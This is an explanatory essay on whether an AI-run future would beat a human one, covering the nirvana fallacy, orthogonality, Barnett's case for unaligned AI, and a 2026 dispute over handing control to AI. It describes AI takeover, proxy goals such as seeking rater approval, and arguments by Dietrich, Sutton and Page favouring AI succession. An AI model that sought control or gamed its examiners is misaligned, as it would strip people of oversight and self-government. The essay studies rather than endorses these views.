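# Comparing flawed humans with an idealized AI: which AI belongs in the comparison?

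## The comparison and how it can go wrong

Much of the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a comparison of two futures. In one, humans keep making the major decisions about the direction of civilization. In the other, AI systems make most of them, either because people gave them the authority or because the systems took it. Philosophers, AI researchers and technology executives disagree about which future would be better, partly because they have different humans and different AI systems in mind.

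A common argument for an AI future, or at least against worrying about one, starts from the human record. People wage war on one another and farm animals cruelly in enormous numbers. Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* essay *The real AI nightmare* (2024) that billions of animals in the United States alone live in captivity without their basic physical and psychological needs met. People who make this argument ask why we should prefer a human future to an AI one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they answer everyday versions of the question, such as what makes humans so special, or whether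 it wouldn't be for the best if a smarter species replaced us.

The complaint about humans is fair, but a list of human crimes is evidence only about humans, and the comparison also requires evidence about the AI.

### Four possible comparisons

Anyone who asks whether humans or AI would do better has to choose which humans and which AI to compare, though the choice usually goes unstated. A *comparison class* is the set of humans or AIs that an argument treats as typical of its side. The humans could be people as they are, including the slaughterhouses they run, or people at their best, who live up to the ideals they profess and correct their mistakes. The AI could be the *likely AI*, meaning the range of systems that actual training methods would probably produce, weighted by probability, or the *idealized AI*, which is assumed to be wise, benevolent and humanlike, with no account of how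 training would make it so.

| | Likely AI | Idealized AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans as they are | Real against real. Evidence about both sides can settle the answer. | Real against ideal. The AI wins almost by definition. |
| Humans at their best | Ideal against real. Humans win almost by definition, and by more if the worst imaginable AI stands in for the likely one. | Ideal against ideal. Useful for asking what a good future would be, much less so for predicting one. |

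The everyday argument belongs in the top right. It compares human conduct reported in the news with an imagined AI, but a description of a factory farm is not evidence of how an AI would treat the animals. The reverse error, in the bottom left, compares human love, art and science with the most repellent machine the writer can imagine.

Most of the disagreement is about which description of AI deserves the word "likely", and the table does not settle that. In the supplement, Soares tells a parable about an AI that burns the living world for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches. He means it to illustrate roughly where current methods lead, but a critic could call it a caricature. Both would say they were working in the top left cell, and only evidence about training can show who is right.

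### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

Economists encountered the same mistake in an argument about markets and governments. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the best outcome would require the government, or some other body that does not answer to profit and loss, to pay for research. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected that Arrow had examined the market closely but the government hardly at all. Examining only free enterprise cannot show whether a government would do better.

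In *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, likens comparing a flawed option with an idealized one to a figure-skating judge watching only one skater and giving the prize to the other. The economist Peter Boettke tells an older version, reprinted on the blog Cafe Hayek (2023), in which a Roman emperor hears the first of two singers and gives the prize to the second, assuming the second could be no worse.

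Demsetz called this way of reasoning the *nirvana approach*. Its users compare an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one, find a gap, and conclude that the existing arrangement has failed. Demsetz wanted a *comparative institution approach*, which compares real arrangements with each other. He also named three errors that the nirvana approach invites, all of which have counterparts in arguments about AI.

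"The grass is always greener" is the error of a skating judge who watches only one skater and gives the prize to the other. In the everyday argument, people make the same error when they judge the AI better after looking only at humans.

The "free lunch" error is to ignore what it takes to achieve an improvement. Arrow observed that markets lacked certain contracts that would let inventors pass their risks on to other people. Demsetz replied that such contracts cost something to set up, and that going without them is not wasteful if they cost more than they are worth. Similarly, a mine can be efficient even if the miners leave behind ore that costs too much to dig out. A wise and kind AI, if one is possible, would take research and time to make, and failed attempts along the way would pose dangers. Someone who compares humanity with the finished AI ignores all of this.

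Another error, which Demsetz called "people could be different", is to fault an arrangement for human traits that would turn up under any alternative. Arrow blamed low investment partly on people's dislike of risk, but Demsetz pointed out that civil servants dislike risk too and that politicians are very afraid of losing elections. The error is especially serious in the AI case because humans would build the AI. If humans are greedy, careless and indifferent to animals, then greedy and careless people will choose the training data, set the targets and decide when the product is ready to sell. Someone with a low opinion of humanity therefore has less reason to expect it to produce an idealized AI. Kateman similarly argues that an AI that does what humans want is about as good or as dangerous as the humans who design it.

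In a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz still allows the analyst to use an ideal as a yardstick, provided the analyst measures every practical option against it and picks the one likely to fall least short. So it is legitimate to say that humanity falls far short of decency, but the AI we are likely to get should then be measured against the same standard, and the everyday argument omits this comparison.

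### The same assumptions for both sides

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan proposed a related rule in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*. They worked in public choice, the branch of economics that studies politics with the tools economists use on markets. Their rule is that an analyst who compares two institutions should use the same model of human behaviour in both. If the model treats merchants as self-interested, the analyst may not simply assume that officials are selfless. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the result came from the institutions or from the more favourable assumption about officials. Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025), in *Behavioral symmetry*, quote the broadcaster Alistair Cooke's summary of the idea, that politicians are no different from the rest of us.

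The rule allows that officials may behave better than merchants, but Brennan and Buchanan don't let the analyst assume this from the start. The analyst has to explain the difference, for example by the rules officials work under, and the burden of proof lies with whoever wants different assumptions for the two sides.

This does not apply directly to AI. Brennan and Buchanan had in mind the same human beings in two settings, and an AI is not a human being, so it would be silly to assume that it has a merchant's motives. But the demand for an explanation still applies. Anyone who expects AI to be either kinder than people or ruthless should explain how training would make it so.

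Brennan and Buchanan conclude that people choosing rules should assume somewhat worse behaviour than the record shows. Their reason is that when harm rises faster and faster as behaviour gets worse, a model of average behaviour understates average harm. Suppose half of all monopolists squeeze their customers as hard as they can, while the other half act from public spirit and produce as much as a competitive market would. In Brennan and Buchanan's example, the loss to society is *ks*², where *s* is the shortfall in output and *k* is a constant. If, say, the greedy half fall short by 10 units and the public-spirited half by none, the losses are 100*k* and 0, and the average is 50*k*. A monopolist with the average shortfall of 5 would cause a loss of only 25*k*, half the true average.

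The likely AI is also a range of possible systems, so the same arithmetic applies. An even chance of a harmless system or a ruinous one is a much worse prospect than the certainty of a mildly disappointing one, and a writer who describes only the middle of the range will miss this. But human futures also range from decent governments to tyrannies, so anyone who leans towards the worst case for AI and takes the average for humans has broken the rule of equal assumptions. Leaning towards the worst case was also advice for people designing safeguards, whereas for prediction Brennan and Buchanan thought the ordinary record was the right guide.

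### What spotting the mistake achieves

The emperor's second singer might have been magnificent. The emperor had no grounds for his verdict because he never listened, but the verdict could still have been right. Demsetz understood this. As the Fraser Institute notes, he did not claim that free markets always beat government intervention, and he went on to compare the two.

Likewise, showing that someone has compared real humans with an idealized AI removes one reason to think that an AI future would be at least as good as a human one, but it doesn't show that the AI future would be worse. To show that, a critic needs to compare evidence about the AI that is likely to be built with the actual human record, including wars and animal farming.

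Some versions of the argument also avoid the mistake by being conditional. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI, and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. This claim could be true even if no such AI ever exists. A reader goes wrong by dropping the "if" and treating the conclusion as advice about the systems that companies are actually building. Teslo doubts the condition itself, because it is unclear how anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent.

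### Misaligned and bad are different faults

A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from what its makers or users intended. It need not be evil, though people easily confuse the two. Published definitions vary somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. If an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake, not misalignment. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), separates bad aims from bad execution. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers wanted, and does it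 badly has behaved in an unintended way but had the right objective, whereas misaligned behaviour is typically competent.

All three definitions judge the AI by what somebody intended, and intentions can be bad. Carlsmith makes this point about designers. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes an agent that does what I intend from one that does what is good for me, and warns that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty.

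An AI can be aligned with its makers' wishes and still do terrible things. Kateman's example is farming, where large meat and fish producers have begun to experiment with AI that feeds animals, monitors their growth and controls their behaviour with sounds or electric shocks. A system that did this exactly as its owners wished would spread the cruelty further, with fewer people there to object. An AI might also depart from its makers' wishes and do good. Kateman quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks that a benevolent superintelligence outside human control would still produce a better world, one in which it considered human interests but sometimes let those of animals or AIs outweigh them. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that even if engineers built a genuinely moral artificial agent, they would have no guarantee that its values matched ours.

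Critics who prove that the likely AI is misaligned must still show that it would do worse than humans. To do so, they must show that goals its makers didn't intend would also fail to achieve whatever else is worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that burden. They describe their own values as *cosmopolitan*, meaning that they care about the flourishing of all minds, including ones very unlike ours. They argue that a hastily built superintelligence would fail by that standard too, because most possible minds don't share those values.

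Harm by itself is poor evidence of misalignment, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. To learn which kind of system caused the harm, an investigator has to find out what it was trying to do.

### Where the goals come from, and how the power changes hands

In this dispute, optimists about AI values tend to emphasize pretraining, while pessimists tend to emphasize proxy goals. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by humans. Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding the behaviour they want. A *proxy goal* is something that correlated with the intended goal during training and that the AI pursues instead. Suppose developers want true answers and reward the answers that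 human raters approve of. Raters mostly approve of true answers, so a system that aims at approval earns nearly the same reward as one that aims at truth. The two systems behave differently only when a false answer would please the rater more.

In a *takeover*, an AI, or a person using AI, seizes lasting control without consent. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses the word only for cases where AI systems themselves seize control. He treats separately the people who might use AI to seize power for themselves, and the possibility that the world grows too complex for humans to steer. He notes in a footnote that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's, which is a reminder that "humans as they are" covers very different regimes.

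The idea of a *handover*, in which people choose to give lasting authority to AI systems, has become publicly controversial. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will and in many cases should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report's account of his own views. He called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

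Mills reports that supporters of handing over decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. For cars, this argument passes Demsetz's test because it compares the records of actual machines and actual drivers. It no longer passes when extended to governing a civilization, because no AI has a record of doing that.

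People disagree about where a handover becomes a takeover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, asks how far the AI companies' plans differ from having their AIs take over the world for the right reasons. The answer depends largely on whose consent counts. Teslo finds it hard to see where most of humanity gets to agree to such an arrangement, and if a few executives or officials chose it alone, their handover would be a takeover for everyone else.

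## The case that AI would do no worse than flawed humans

Writers who defend an AI future usually list human crimes and also make a claim about the machines. Their case is only as strong as that claim. Some assume a good AI, while others try to predict the one we will get.

### Dietrich's nice machines

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, specifies a good AI in *After the Humans are Gone*, his 2007 essay in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. He argues that the best thing that could happen to life on Earth, humans included, would be for us to build intelligent machines and then go extinct.

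Dietrich starts with the harm people do to other species. The biologist E. O. Wilson had estimated that half of them would be gone in a century if people kept destroying habitats at the current rate, and Dietrich concludes that "humans are asteroids". He adds that ordinary people, behaving more or less normally, lie, steal, assault, abuse children and discriminate. He expects education, the usual remedy, to fail or to require draconian measures, because he thinks evolution built much of this behaviour into us. His main example is that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed. Similarly, a male langur monkey that takes over a troop kills the infants his predecessor fathered. Dietrich also explains rape in evolutionary terms, relying on a book by Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer that many other scholars rejected.

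Dietrich grants that people also produce art, science and heroism, and that these once justified our continued existence. He thinks they no longer do if machines could carry them on. So he proposes replacing humans with a race of machines "that implement only what is good about humanity". He rates the prospects of building them as modestly high because, in his view, the mind runs on algorithms. Once researchers know these algorithms, they could remove at least some of the parts responsible for our worst behaviour and build in moral theories that treat all beings fairly.

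Dietrich's machines are idealized AI almost by definition. They are conscious, have hopes and cares, and are far more moral than we are, though he says they would fall short of perfect angels. The objection he spends most time on also takes their goodness for granted. It is that machines born with a finished scientific outlook, who never believed thunder was Thor's hammer, would feel no awe and so make no art or great science. Dietrich replies that they would inherit the problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness resists explanation, and would find plenty to wonder at in them.

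As a conditional claim, the argument is hard to refute on its own terms, although many people would deny that a better replacement gives anyone a reason to die. As a forecast, it depends on engineers being able to write out the algorithms of a mind and delete the bad ones. Engineers today instead train a system on data and rewards, and then try to find out what they have made.

Brennan and Buchanan's rule requires an explanation for treating humans and machines differently, and Dietrich offers one, which is that machines have no ancestors who competed for mates. That would remove one source of cruelty. But farmers keep hens in cages because cages are cheap, not because of a mating instinct, and a machine with a production target could have the same reason.

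### Sutton, Page and the idea of succession

Richard Sutton is a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. He defends the replacement of humans partly by arguing that nobody can stop it. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for the change without fearing it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he based his argument on four premises: no single authority speaks for humanity or decides how the world should run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI or to augmented humans, and added that people can choose to regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

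None of the four steps addresses whether the successors would be good. The last step would hold at least as well for a ruthless AI. The only reassurance comes from comparing the successors to children, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has objected that corporations are an equally accurate comparison.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, went further, by the physicist Max Tegmark's account. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a long argument at a party between Page and Elon Musk. Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free and didn't try to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page at times called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who treats a form of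 life as inferior merely because it is made of silicon.

The accusation is fair against anyone who thinks a machine's suffering could never matter, but it doesn't address Musk's question about how the digital minds would behave. Someone who cares equally about every mind has just as much reason to ask that question, since a ruthless AI could mistreat other digital minds as well as people.

Musk seems to have softened. Teslo quotes him as saying that superintelligence expanding into space would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo also quotes, uses the same image and says that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Teslo thinks few people welcome human extinction in this way. A bootloader is also only as useful as the program it starts,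 and the metaphor doesn't address how good the AI would be, which is the point in dispute.

### Barnett's argument about unaligned AI

In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a more careful argument that doesn't depend on the AI being wise. He asked how a total utilitarian would judge a future run by *unaligned* AI, meaning AI that doesn't share human preferences. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of welfare, which some measure by happiness and others by satisfied preferences. They count everyone's welfare equally, whatever they are made of. Barnett concluded that, by this standard, it is unclear whether the unaligned future would be worse than one in which AI serves human wishes.

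Barnett first argues that very few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, which they do less and less, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as when farmers breed animals for meat. Most people also want to leave wilderness alone, whereas a total utilitarian might prefer to intervene to help wild animals, or to cover protected land with data centres that supported immense numbers of conscious AIs. No country has tried the coercive measures that total utilitarianism might recommend to raise its birth rate. Giving people what they want is therefore very different from maximizing welfare.

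Barnett expects that if AI served people faithfully, they would spend most of the proceeds on comfort, health and wealth for themselves and their families. AI systems would do the work, and he thinks whether those systems were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper to run, and little on moral concern. An economy run by unaligned AI would face much the same costs, so he sees little reason to expect more conscious minds in the human-led future.

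The unaligned AI also may not be very alien. Developers would pretrain it largely on human text, so it would pick up many human concepts of what is valuable, and Barnett expects those concepts to influence its preferences. He admits that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences, and how far pretraining instils values is an empirical question. But he sees little reason to expect a goal as perverse as turning everything into paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned AI's goal.

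Even an AI with a strange goal might be conscious and enjoy achieving it. Barnett compares an AI's wish for paperclips with a person's wish for a luxury watch. Neither is worth much in itself, but satisfying either might feel good. He doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses are probably conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved at least twice. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a computer could imitate.

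Barnett claims only that total utilitarians, who often treat extinction by AI as the loss of nearly all future value, have forgotten that an AI civilization would still exist. He says alignment is clearly valuable to anyone who cares about the people now alive or the survival of the human species. He has since called human extinction a devastating tragedy and said he doesn't want anyone to be forcibly replaced.

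The charge of idealization is not enough to refute this argument. Barnett says he is describing the AI that humans are likely to build even if they fail to solve some of the technical problems of alignment, and he compares it with humans as they are, including their greed and factory farming. Both sides of the comparison are realistic, so a critic has to show that one of the argument's steps is false.

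One critic used a toy model to compare how much weight aligned and unaligned AIs would give to utilitarianism. In the model, there are a million possible values, and humans hold a thousand of them with equal weight, including utilitarianism. An aligned AI would therefore give utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds *S* of the million values, drawn at random. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/*S*. Multiplying the two gives an expected weight of 1/1,000,000 whatever *S* is, which is a thousandth of the weight the aligned AI would give it.

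The result depends on the assumption that the AI's values are drawn at random, which Barnett denies. Suppose instead that the AI has an even chance of getting the human mix of values from pretraining, and otherwise gets a random draw. The expected weight rises to about 1/2,000, and the aligned AI is only twice as good. So the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how much of human morality the AI picks up from the training text. But picking up human values can at best make the unaligned AI as good as the aligned one. For it to do better, something would have to make it more utilitarian than the people who wrote the text. Barnett thinks this could easily happen, because people are not very utilitarian themselves.

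He also answers that every generation hands the world to successors whose values it cannot foresee. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed 500 years ago. Yet few people regard the next generation as a catastrophe. The critic replies that future humans will share far more of our background than an AI would. That seems right, but it makes the disagreement one of degree.

Another objection is that anyone who deliberately set out to create as many good lives as possible could probably create far more welfare than arises as a by-product of making consumer goods. If so, the average consumer's habits matter much less than whether humans or AIs would include more thoughtful altruists, and humans include at least a few. Barnett replies that a being who makes itself happy adds as much to the total as an altruist who makes somebody else happy, and that unaligned AIs might be very numerous. This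 reply works only if the AIs want good experiences for themselves. Current training might instead produce systems that care about outcomes in the world and not about how they feel, and even a very large population of them could contain very little happiness.

Barnett's argument is weakest here, because it combines several uncertain claims about minds not yet built. It also matters less to people who aren't total utilitarians. But it shows that someone with a low opinion of humanity can make a serious case without assuming that AI will be wise. Barnett also rejects the advice to keep humans in charge to keep options open, because he sees no reason to trust human choices in particular.

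### Does greater intelligence bring better morals?

Page's confidence about free digital minds needs support, which many people find in the belief that smarter beings are morally better. This belief has some appeal because moral reformers have often won by argument. Peter Singer has compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go, from concern for their own tribe to concern for strangers and animals.

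Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, makes the belief more precise. If moral realism is right and careful reasoning can discover moral truths, a superintelligence should discover more of them than we have, as it would discover more mathematics. If anyone who fully understands a moral truth is also moved to act on it, the superintelligence would then behave better than we do, even if its makers had trained it carelessly. There is usually no reason given to expect the idealized AI, and these assumptions would provide one.

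The step from knowing what is right to doing it is the hardest to believe. People often do what they think is wrong, and many who consider factory farming cruel still buy the meat. The complaint against humanity depends on cases like this. Dietrich's version is especially awkward for Page, because the cleverest species on the planet is also doing the most damage. A realist can answer that human appetites override reason, and that a machine without them would be guided more by reason. That may be right, but training would give the machine goals of its own, and those could override reason too.

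The moral truth might also be bad for us. If total utilitarianism were true, an AI that discovered and obeyed it might decide to use the matter in our bodies and cities to support happier minds. A convinced moral realist would have to call that an improvement, but it would do little to reassure most people who ask whether AI would do better than humans.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the standard reply to hopes of this kind in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. An extremely intelligent agent in this sense might have the final goal of counting grains of sand or making paperclips.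 It could understand that humans find this pointless and carry on anyway, because its goal doesn't depend on what humans find worthwhile.

Bostrom designed the thesis to be compatible with moral realism. Even if moral truths exist and would motivate any fully rational being, he thought someone could still build a system that was superb at planning but lacked whatever part of rationality responds to moral truth. A realist may refuse to call such a system fully rational, but it would be just as dangerous.

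"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an agent whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom himself thought people might predict an AI's goals from its design or from a human template it inherited. Orthogonality therefore refutes the claim that any superintelligence must be good, but it gives no reason to expect that the AI we build will care about paperclips, so Barnett can accept it in full.

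In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who warn of extinction have misused the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They take the standard argument to combine this thesis with the premise that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They reply that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. To outdo humans at everything, the AI would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the narrower skill of reaching whatever goal one has. If the word has the same meaning in both premises, they think at least one premise is false.

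This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that a very intelligent AI would be unstoppable and single-minded. It is weaker if instrumental skill alone could put an AI beyond human control, which it may well do, since planning, persuasion, hacking and engineering are all ways of getting things done. An AI could also be able to reflect on its goals and still keep them, because it would have to judge them by some standard and might use those same goals. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very great damage. Their paper weakens one argument for doom but doesn't support Page's optimism.

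### The handover dispute of November 2026

Executives at the leading AI companies took up a more practical version of the question in November 2026. The dispute began with a report by the Axios journalist Madison Mills, which attributed to Dario Amodei and others the view that people should give up some control once AI is demonstrably better than every human at curing disease, keeping people safe or averting disasters. On this view, clinging to control after that point would be irrational, and perhaps wrong.

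Mills drew on Amodei's earlier remarks. In a *New York Times* interview that February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Another piece of evidence was an old Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation, and doubts that the wording was Amodei's or that the company had fully approved it.

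The word "demonstrably" makes this argument much better than the everyday one, because it means people should wait until they have evidence about the actual AI. Such evidence is easy to imagine for medical diagnosis, where doctors and machines can examine the same patients and somebody can later check who was right. It is harder to get for governing a society, because people disagree about what counts as governing well, the results take decades to appear, and a failed trial might be impossible to reverse. An AI that aimed only at its examiners' approval would also do well for as long as they could mark it down.

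Amodei denied holding the view the report ascribed to him. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI and has mixed views on automating particular tasks. He thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. According to Castro, Amodei likened the case for rule by AI to the old case for autocracy, arguing that a central authority might make decisions more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination.

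In this answer, Amodei rejects the condition as well as the conclusion. If legitimacy matters in its own right, proof that an AI would govern better does not show that it should govern, just as proof that a foreign king would run a country well gives him no claim to the throne. Much of the argument about flawed humans and better machines rests on the assumption that the better decision-maker ought to decide, but Amodei's stated position is that this is false for government.

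Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic, and Axios told *Newsweek* that it stood by its story. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, however, checked the denial against Amodei's public statements and found them consistent.

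Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate democratic process would start with the question of whether to build machines that replace people at all. He says the companies have already made that choice for everyone.

Rival executives also defended human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else.

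Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, questioned whether support for a handover comes from belief in a better AI. In a Harvard lecture in October, which he adapted as the essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he described an industry that largely expects machines to replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. An employee of a large AI lab similarly told Teslo that permanent rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived.

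Ball rejects the claim that handing control to AI is inevitable. He points out that if people who held this view five or ten years ago had been told what AI can do today, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He concedes he could be wrong, particularly if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. Every alternative to a handover he has seen looks to him either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, companies that build it may end up handing over control even if nobody has shown that the AI would do better.

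## The charge that this case imagines the wrong AI

Critics think that when Musk asks how digital minds would behave, Page and other optimists imagine a wise and gentle machine without asking whether anyone knows how to build one.

### Children and corporations

Paul Christiano made this objection in 2018. He had met many people who felt we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do. They agreed that turning the universe into paperclips would be a disaster, but they couldn't believe a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano suspected they were thinking of AI as a child. Children often do things their parents would never have chosen, and good parents learn to be glad of it.

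Christiano thought a corporation was just as good an analogy for AI as a child. People create corporations, as they create AI, to get useful work done. If we can realistically imagine automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange art, we can just as realistically imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing profit, or some relic of profit that had lost its original purpose. That future might have some value, but it isn't obvious that it would. Christiano called both analogies inaccurate and said that no crude analogy could settle such a complicated question.

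He also worried that compassion would mislead people. Whether an AI can suffer is a separate question from whether it would do good with power. A prisoner of war can feel pain, which is a reason not to hurt him but not a reason to put him in command of the army. Someone who argues warmly that we should care about AI welfare can easily slip into arguing that we should be content with whatever AI chooses to do.

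Developers could make this slip more tempting by training an AI to be likeable. Christiano imagined a PepsiCo-like AI that was better than humans at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubted it looked like a moral monster. According to ICLR Blogposts, many current systems already produce output that people perceive as humanlike, sometimes by design and sometimes as a by-product of training.

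Barnett replies in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that his sympathy for unaligned AI doesn't come from comparing it to children. Christiano's objection therefore works much better against Sutton, who does make that comparison, than against Barnett.

### An unaligned AI that might be a good successor

Christiano didn't think that every unaligned AI would waste the universe. He called an AI aligned if it tries to do what people want, and a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9 on average, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9.

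His example of an unaligned AI that might pass this test is a simulated civilization. Suppose we had enough computing power to simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting it as needed until it produced intelligent creatures with a civilization. Shortly before they caught up with us, we would show them the real world and hand it over to them. They would run on computers, so they might think much faster than we do and survive an ecological collapse that would kill us. Nobody would have trained them to want what we want, but they would have arisen in much the same way as we did.

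Christiano defends the idea with the golden rule. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world, but a civilization like it would receive one elsewhere. He thought this would be better than every civilization running a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilizations would accept new worlds without giving one up. But the simulators could study how their simulated creatures behave and hand over their world only to those who would have been equally generous in their place. Generous civilizations would then exchange worlds with one another, and selfish ones would still face the risk of extinction.

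Christiano called the scheme completely insane, and it is no guide to what companies are building. But it shows that an AI can be unaligned without being worthless. We have some reason to trust the simulated people because they have a history like ours and somebody has tested how they would treat others. A sceptic could say that they are acceptable only because they would probably turn out rather like us. That seems right, but then an optimist has to explain why ordinary training would also produce AIs that are like us.

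Christiano guessed in 2018 that unaligned AIs, flourishing in their own way, would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by building them instead of aligned ones. He said more thought might move the figure down to zero or above 90%. He sounded gloomier on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that a definite and total failure of alignment would mean losing close to 100% of humanity's potential, though the result probably wouldn't be as bad as a barren Earth. The two estimates don't quite conflict, because the average unaligned AI could be much better than the worst.

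Even if people knew how to build an AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned one, because it would let them keep thinking about what they wanted before doing anything irreversible.

### Alexander's two stories

In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human* (2024), Scott Alexander describes what he thinks optimists and pessimists are picturing. In his optimistic story, AIs are like R2-D2 or Isaac Asimov's robots. They live peacefully alongside people, some people merge with them, and robots and cyborgs then set out to settle the galaxy. Their art may baffle us as much as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman, but it is still art. They have political squabbles and build monuments to the great robots of the past. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everyone and turns the galaxy, including every record that humans existed,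 into paperclips.

Alexander could side with Page if he believed the optimistic story. He expects something between that story and a pessimistic one, which might be catastrophic or basically fine depending on the details. One detail is consciousness, which might come with any information processing good enough to outcompete us, or only with a few unusual kinds. Another is whether the AIs would be separate individuals, since many copies working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. A third is whether they would share human pursuits such as physics and music. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips. But human music seems to be a by-product of how our brains are built, and an AI optimized for one goal might have none.

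He is most confident that people won't merge with AI by default, so humans shouldn't count on sharing in the AIs' success that way. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

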